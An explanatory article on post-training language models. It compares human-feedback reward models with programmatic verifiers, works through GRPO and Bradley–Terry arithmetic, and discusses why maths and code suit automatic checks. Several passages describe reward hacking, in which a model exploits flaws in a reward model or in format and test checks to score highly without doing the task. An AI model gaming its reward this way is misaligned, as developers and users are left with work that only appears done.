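# Why training on checkable rewards favours maths and coding over vague goals, and where human feedback is still needed

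## How do rewards train a language model after pretraining?

A large language model first learns to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, a neural network processes a huge body of writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The resulting model is fluent and has a lot of knowledge, but it is not yet an assistant. It continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful, capable and well behaved.

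The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, just as it learned from web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains the limits of this method. Good demonstrations cost a lot, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy, whereas most people can say which of two answers is better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that a model which only imitates human reasoning cannot easily surpass it.

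Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This works only if the scorer can tell how well the model did.

### The objective

The model under training is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which may be a short answer or a long working session. On one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering (Nathan Lambert, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, talk at Cornell, 2026). The reward R(x, y) is the numerical score given to a rollout.

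Maximising the reward alone is risky, because the score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want. So they usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over the responses the policy now produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

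The goal of training is then the expected reward minus this charge:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weight β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the policy gives some response ten times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for that response is 0.23, close to a quarter of the reward if a correct answer scores 1. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023 and hardly matters.

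Developers use penalty weights across that whole range. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.1 in single-task experiments for *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of openly documented models. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the point of comparison changed during training. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

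### Two places to get a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can share this objective, but they differ in what they use as R.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward for a response y to a prompt x is a learned score, r(x, y). It comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), whose method later work followed, used rankings from about 40 contractors, who compared between four and nine responses at a time to some 33,000 prompts. The reward model then scored responses from the language model being trained to another 31,000 prompts, without human involvement.

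$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In RLVR the reward comes from a verifier, which checks the response and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$\text{RLVR:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad v(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

The reward of 1 for a correct answer is a convention. Lambert and colleagues used 10, which in this objective amounts to using 1 and dividing β by 10.

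Lambert's textbook compares two prompts. The first is a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the reply means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, with no definitive answer to compare it with. The second is a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program can score the reply by extracting the final number and checking whether it is 77. The reply's reasoning, style and length don't affect the score, and the same reply gets the same score every time.

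A developer can add the two kinds of score together. When Lambert and colleagues tried this on grade-school maths problems, using the verifier alone worked better, and the reward model's scores seemed to introduce noise.

### What a program can check

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sorts verifiable rewards into three kinds.

- **Matching a known answer.** The verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. This suits maths problems with a definite result.
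- **Executing code.** An interpreter runs the program that the model wrote, usually against unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs they should give. In the strict version every test must pass. Some setups give partial credit.
- **Checking a stated constraint.** A script confirms that the response obeys an explicit instruction about its form, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs.

The second kind is why the rewards are called "verifiable". Lambert recalls that the method was nearly named "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic but not programming, where many programs can be correct and a test suite can accept any that works without anyone having written a solution beforehand.

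The third kind was part of RLVR from the start, though it has less to do with reasoning than the term now suggests. Of the roughly 30,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR, half were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint and half were maths. They left code execution to future work. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on all three kinds: stored answers for maths, test cases for competition programming, and a format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

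Either kind of reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the intended task. Liu and colleagues describe repetitive, wordy or overblown answers that a reward model rates highly but people rate poorly. Mroueh notes that constraint checks have produced the same failure in runs with a weak KL penalty.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

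The objective defines what to maximise but not how to maximise it. After each rollout, the training algorithm computes which change to the parameters would make that response more likely, then multiplies the change by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the rollout did than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the policy always passes a problem, another pass on it should have an advantage of zero.

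The algorithm therefore needs an estimate of what to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, gets it from another network, the value model, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same prompt G times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. If the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, a rollout i with reward r<sub>i</sub> gets the advantage

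$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update therefore pushes the model more strongly towards each correct attempt than away from each wrong one. If only one attempt had been correct, the push towards it would have been stronger still, with an advantage of +2.65. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains muddled steps, the update reinforces those too.

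If all eight attempts are wrong, the mean is 0 and every reward equals it, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from these attempts, although they took as much computing as before. The same happens when all eight are correct. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, only that term remains in the objective (*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, 2026), and it does not favour any attempt over the others.

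Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the GRPO update when rewards are pass-or-fail. If k of G attempts are correct, the update is the difference between the average correct and the average incorrect response, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. This standard deviation is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all of them are correct or all are incorrect.

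If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group are correct or all are wrong is p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>, which *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses to choose training prompts. With eight attempts, the chance is under 1 percent for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66 percent for one it solves one time in twenty. Sixty-four attempts, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, would reduce that 66 percent to about 4 percent but take eight times as much computation. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, and so give no training signal. That figure describes one dataset and one set of solve rates, and a developer who picks problems to suit the model can get a much lower one. *DAPO* (2025) instead keeps sampling and discards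 every prompt whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

As training goes on, the model comes to succeed on every attempt at easy prompts and may still fail every attempt at hard ones, leaving fewer prompts with mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such runs, advises logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since learning can stop while other metrics still look healthy.

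A reward model seldom leaves GRPO without a training signal, because its scores lie on a continuous scale and eight answers will almost never tie. Some answers will almost always count as better than the rest, even if all eight are poor. This helps only if the differences in score reflect differences in quality. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, but the method also works with pass-or-fail checks, which were paired with it later. For such checks, Mroueh proves that, under idealised conditions, repeated updates bring the success rate on a prompt to a fixed point above its starting value.

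### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarise text. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a general instruction-following model. They applied supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, fitted a reward model to comparisons, and then trained against that reward model with PPO. These three steps became the standard recipe. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

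The idea of rewarding a model for correct answers is about as old as reinforcement learning, and several groups tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023. Lambert and colleagues named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. They used it as a modest last step after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, while the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5 percent.

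OpenAI had already shown o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a chart of its accuracy on competition maths rising during reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model, with 16 attempts at each question and only rule-based rewards. Over 10,400 steps the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew longer during training, and it began checking and revising its own work without having been shown how.

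Other developers followed quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures reproduced by Lambert, that post-training used 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 and will use 55 percent by the end of 2026.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To address these problems in DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back supervised fine-tuning and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, judged pairs of answers to produce the preference data for helpfulness. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

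## Why do maths and coding suit automatic rewards better than vague goals?

A training run has to score a very large number of attempts, which is easy for maths problems with stored answers and hard for career advice. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. For example, a sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that any task "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI".

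Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- **Fast checks.** Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Checks that scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- **Low noise.** The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward.** The check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

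Competition maths has the first four properties but not continuous reward, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei argues that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous measure. That average measures how often a model succeeds, but not which of two correct solutions is better. Some problems have all five properties, such as Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by repeatedly proposing and testing candidates. Every candidate has an exact size, so even a slight improvement earns a better score.

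As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few cases could have contradicted the law. Wei also describes ease of training as "proportional" to verifiability but offers no scale for measuring it, so the law works better as a rule of thumb about where training will succeed first.

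### Practice needs repetition

Wei's properties mostly describe how answers are checked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more weight on the model's attempts in a November 2025 passage reproduced by Willison (2025). Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, and sets three conditions. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the beginning, efficient, so that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

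In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Coding fits well because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and let an agent (a model that acts through software tools) work on each one. Any difference in the results then comes from what the agents did.

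Patel's main example of a task that fits badly is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Success is often easy to verify, for example by checking whether an order went through. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack instead, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this difficulty is an underrated reason why progress on computer use has been "so slow", alongside a shortage of good visual training data and the large number of tokens video uses.

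More recent results do not support the word "slow". On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, people completed about 72 percent of tasks and the best early model about 12 percent, according to the leaderboard site Steel. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent and the best agent at 90.2 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark. The human figure comes from the uncorrected version, so the comparison is rough, but the corrections cannot explain such a large rise.

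The benchmark's makers have also released a harder test, OSWorld 2.0. According to the research group Epoch AI, its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. A strict score counts only tasks the agent completes in full, while a partial score counts the checkpoints it reaches. In the makers' own run, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6 percent strict and 54.8 percent partial. Steel also lists a run of the later Claude Opus 5 by Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, at 31.4 percent strict and 68.3 percent partial. Anthropic reported 41.7 percent strict and 77.9 percent partial for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading.

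AI models still score lower on computer use than on maths. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and its partial score as 72.6 percent on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark. It is harder to tell whether computer use also trails coding, because the same model scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and benchmark authors choose how hard to make their tasks.

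Patel's explanation holds up better than his description of the pace. He predicted that computer use would improve quickly once AI could build faithful copies of applications. The benchmarks, at least, have become much easier to repeat. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems with it and moved it to cloud machines that run 50 times as many attempts in parallel. That shows a computer task can become grindable, but not how the leading developers trained their models or how well those models cope with live websites that change from day to day.

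How well models do at a task depends on what developers choose to train on, as well as on checkability and repetition. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy saying in April 2026 that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". As evidence, Dubach cites the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to what the developer put into training. Models may be ahead in maths and code partly because developers are interested in those subjects.

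None of Wei, Karpathy or Patel rated tasks on each condition separately, so the entries below are judgements. "In a simulator" means the task meets the condition only after someone has built a copy of the software involved.

| Condition | Competition maths | Code with tests | Operating a computer | Writing an essay | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |
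| Fast check | Yes | Usually | In a simulator | No | No |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | In a simulator | No | No |
| Low noise | Yes | Depends on the tests | Partly | No | No |
| Graded score | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Automatic reward | Yes | Yes | In a simulator | No | Partly |
| Many affordable attempts | Yes | Yes | In a simulator | Yes | No |
| Fresh start each time | Yes | Yes | In a simulator | Yes | No |
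| Identical parallel copies | Yes | Yes | In a simulator | Yes | No |

Writing essays and running businesses are both poorly suited to automatic rewards, for different reasons. There is no reliable way to score essays, though a model can easily write a thousand from the same prompt. The money a business makes can serve as its score, but nobody can run the same company a thousand times from the same starting point. A better way to judge results would therefore help much more with essays than with businesses.

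Computer use also rates only "partly" for low noise. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of those verdicts were wrong.

### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

Cheap checks and cheap repetition matter because a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the policy passes a task with probability p, the average information in one result is

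$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward gives the most information when the model succeeds 50 percent of the time, averaging exactly 1 bit per attempt. At a 1 percent success rate, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, so the model needs about 12 attempts to receive one bit. A success gives 6.6 bits because it is unexpected, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each of the 99 failures gives about 0.014 bits because failure is expected. A 99 percent success rate is just as uninformative, because passes are then expected.

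Training makes up for this by using a large number of answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each question. That would be 166,400 answers if each step covered only one question, and each step covered many. A person who spent five minutes on each answer would need almost 14,000 hours to grade 166,400 of them, or about seven years of full-time work. A program that compares final answers can grade them in minutes.

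The speed of the check matters less when the attempts are long. In the Microsoft AI run that Lambert described, the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes, so a five-minute test suite would add little time. Automatic checking still matters because no person has to do it.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

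At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text, because that is how many bits it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. As the model gets better at predicting text, each token gives it less new information, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's assumed storage capacity of about 30 trillion bits by its assumed 10 trillion training tokens, and also gets 3 bits per token.

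In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes a whole attempt before receiving any reward. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, and a later version used 23,000. Ord therefore assumes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, about 30,000 times the first figure and 3 million times the second.

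The figures for reinforcement learning assume a strict pass-or-fail reward. They also assume the maximum of one bit per attempt, which is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1 percent success rate, the million-token attempts would yield about one bit per 12 million tokens.

Ord's estimate gives upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less from either method. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is useless. So the ratio doesn't mean that an hour of reinforcement learning is a million times less useful, as the gains in maths and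 coding show. The estimate does explain why developers favour tasks that they can run and score in bulk. If a task can only run a few dozen times, its pass-or-fail results add up to a few dozen bits at most.

### Preparing a task for automatic checks

Few tasks come with a quick check, so somebody usually has to build one. Wei points out that this advance work can make a task far easier to verify. Checking an answer to a hard competition problem may mean solving the problem again, but with an answer key, a program only has to compare two numbers. Reading unfamiliar code to see whether it works can take as long as writing it, while a good set of tests gives a result in seconds. Someone writes the key or tests once, and the developer can reuse them for every attempt in every training run.

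Preparation doesn't always make every answer easy to check. In Wei's example, the task is to name a Dutch footballer. With a list of famous Dutch players, a checker can confirm many answers immediately, but still has to research an obscure player who isn't on the list.

Answer keys are less useful for more advanced maths because they exist only for problems that someone has already solved, and they cover only the final answer, so they can't confirm a proof. Formal proof avoids both limits. Mathematicians state a theorem in a programming language such as Lean and write the proof as code, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't require an existing proof, so in principle a developer can reward a model for proving something that nobody has proved, as long as someone has stated it correctly in the formal language. The program confirms only that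 the proof establishes the statement as written, so it wouldn't catch an error in the statement itself.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow, specialised work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already published the proof in 1995, and the models turned this long and very difficult argument into one that a computer can check. If models can do this routinely, they can also do much of the preparation for training on other parts of mathematics, just as Patel expects them to build the copies of applications needed for computer use.

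### Is checking really easier than solving?

Wei's examples might suggest that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes a similar view to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues against this claim.

According to the essay, the intuition that solutions are easier to check than to find comes from the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that some of them are hard to solve. But this comparison leaves out every problem whose solutions are hard to check. The essay's counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.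 A commenter adds the more practical example that anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Commenters on the essay say that the person checking doesn't have to accept every answer. One would send back any program whose behaviour was unclear and ask for a simpler one. Another argues that "verify" should mean checking an answer together with the evidence for it. In the prime-number case, the solver could supply the two primes along with the product, which would make the check easy. The same principle applies when models are trained on formal proofs. A proof that the checker can't verify earns no reward, so training favours proofs that it can.

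Defenders of the essay answer that checking works badly when someone is trying to get a faulty solution past it. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. One example is enough to show that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none means ruling out every possible attack. Their opponents reply that people can delegate work safely as long as bad work has a meaningful chance of being caught.

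For training, which side is right depends on how strongly the model is pushed to exploit flaws in the check. A model can do this through reward hacking without intending to deceive anyone. A formal proof is hard to exploit this way, unlike a thin set of tests. Wei's argument doesn't depend on the broader claim anyway, since he lists tasks that are slower to check than to attempt, such as fact-checking an essay or testing whether a new diet is healthy. Verifier's law predicts only that AI will improve more slowly on these tasks.

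### Four reasons a goal is vague

An essay's factual claims are slow to check, but enough work would settle whether they are true. Whether the essay is good is a different kind of question. Goals can be vague for four reasons, and preparation helps with some much more than others.

Some goals have no agreed standard. Two experienced editors can understand a short story equally well and disagree about whether it deserves publication, and no stored answer could show that either is wrong. A developer can collect more opinions and reward the model for matching the average, but this trains the model towards the most common taste among the people asked.

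Other goals have several standards that are each fairly clear but conflict with one another. A leaflet about a medicine, for example, should be both complete and short. Suppose leaflet A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for brevity, and leaflet B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If completeness counts for 80 percent of the total, A wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Even a program that measured both qualities perfectly couldn't determine which leaflet to reward until someone chose the weights. Choosing them makes the task checkable, but anyone who would have chosen differently will think the model has learned the wrong thing.

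The right answer can also depend on who is asking. "Should I leave my job to start a company?" calls for one reply to a person with two years of savings and another to a person with a sick child and no other health insurance. The reward in section 1's objective, R(x, y), scores a response to a prompt. If the prompt leaves out the facts that matter, the same response deserves a high score from one person and a low score from another, so no single score is correct. More context helps, and so does a model that asks questions before it answers, but neither fully solves the problem, since people are often unsure what they want until they have seen a few options.

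Finally, some goals have a clear standard, but the result arrives too late to train on. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Patel's examples are winning a court case, making money in the markets and getting a candidate elected. A developer could instead reward an early sign of success, such as a rise in the polls, but this brings back the problem of noise, because candidates who lead in the polls sometimes lose. The delay also makes it hard to tell which actions mattered. A campaign manager makes thousands of decisions, gets one result that depends partly on luck, and can't rerun the election with a single decision changed.

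## What does a reward model built from human preferences cost, and why does it err?

When a task has no answer key, a developer can still ask people which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses a limited number of these choices to train the reward model, which then scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts the next token, and add one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Nobody tells the network what that number should be, because the data contain only choices. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

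$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, where y<sub>w</sub> is the response the person chose and y<sub>l</sub> is the other one:

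$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Suppose 73 percent of people prefer A to B. If the model gives both the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 3, the average loss rises to 0.86, because a confident prediction of A produces a large loss whenever someone chooses B. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the predicted probability of someone choosing A is exactly 73 percent, so the fitted gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

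Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model, and set it at the average score of the human-written demonstrations. Unlike a verifier's score of 1, which means that a response passed a test, a high reward-model score means only that people would probably prefer the response to others. Lambert notes that raters still pick an answer when every answer in a comparison is wrong.

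A preference label also doesn't record why someone chose an answer. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun, someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. The reward model has to infer from many other choices which of these qualities mattered, and if better answers also tend to be longer, it can learn to reward length.

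### What the labels cost

People can't score every response in a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, or even in a small one. A run with 120 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces 61,440 responses, which would take about 2,050 hours to score at two minutes each. The delay would be an even bigger problem than the wages, because each update has to wait until all 512 responses in that step have scores, which would take 17 hours of reading. With a reward model, people give their preferences beforehand and the model scores the new responses in moments.

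The price of a label varies with the difficulty of the task. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-annotated example, based on a 2021 source, and $0.001 to $0.01 for one annotated by a language model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost $0.083 each and labels from GPT-5.2 about $0.001. Deciding whether a short comment is hateful takes much less time than comparing two long answers. At the study's pay rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, a two-minute comparison would cost $0.40 in wages. An expert in medicine or law would presumably cost far more.

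Developers usually buy these labels in bulk. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and typically runs for six weeks. Developers refine the instructions with the vendor during the first weeks and often throw out much of the early data. Larger efforts cost millions, and Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions on data that never reaches a final model.

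Preference data becomes less useful as the model changes, whereas an answer key stays correct whichever model is being trained. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in their tendencies and mistakes. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer who wants to keep improving a model this way has to keep buying labels.

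Datasets have nevertheless grown far beyond InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, mainly because models now do much of the labelling. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists two sets from 2024, one of 80,000 pairs for a reward model from the Chinese company Skywork and one of more than 2.4 million pairs, from a mixture of people and AI, for InternLM2. In 2025 Skywork selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million for its next series.

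No published figure shows how far AI labels have replaced human ones by 2026. Manning's edition of Lambert's textbook, in its introduction to the chapters on data, describes AI-generated data as "increasingly replacing human annotation". Lambert also writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Many new teams use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead of human labels, and some have a model grade responses against a written rubric.

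Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that cheaper labels from language models were not as good as human ones. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset, then added pairs vetted by either language models or people. Vetting by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human vetting raised it by 2.3. The language models did better when their prompts included similar examples that people had already labelled.

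Human judgement alone helped little, however. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1. When they could also use search engines and language models, and have code tested, the gain reached 3.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from the time and tools to check an answer, which make good labels more expensive. These tests covered only the first round of the process and used AI judges from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

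### How accurate are raters and reward models?

Even expensive labels are inconsistent. The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time.

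The reward models may have reached the limit set by human disagreement, depending on how that disagreement was spread across pairs. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could predict an individual's choice more than about 73 percent of the time, and the reward models were close to the limit. If every pair split people 84 to 16, two people would still agree about 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84 percent of the time. The reward models could therefore have been as much as 12 points short of the limit.

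Newer benchmarks reduce this problem by using responses that are clearly better or worse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, and the leading ones scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

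The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7 percent on safety, but 77.6 percent on maths and 66.3 percent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most of the other leading models scored below 55 percent on precise instructions. A few lines of code can check for the letter u without error, and they used programs like this to decide which responses were correct.

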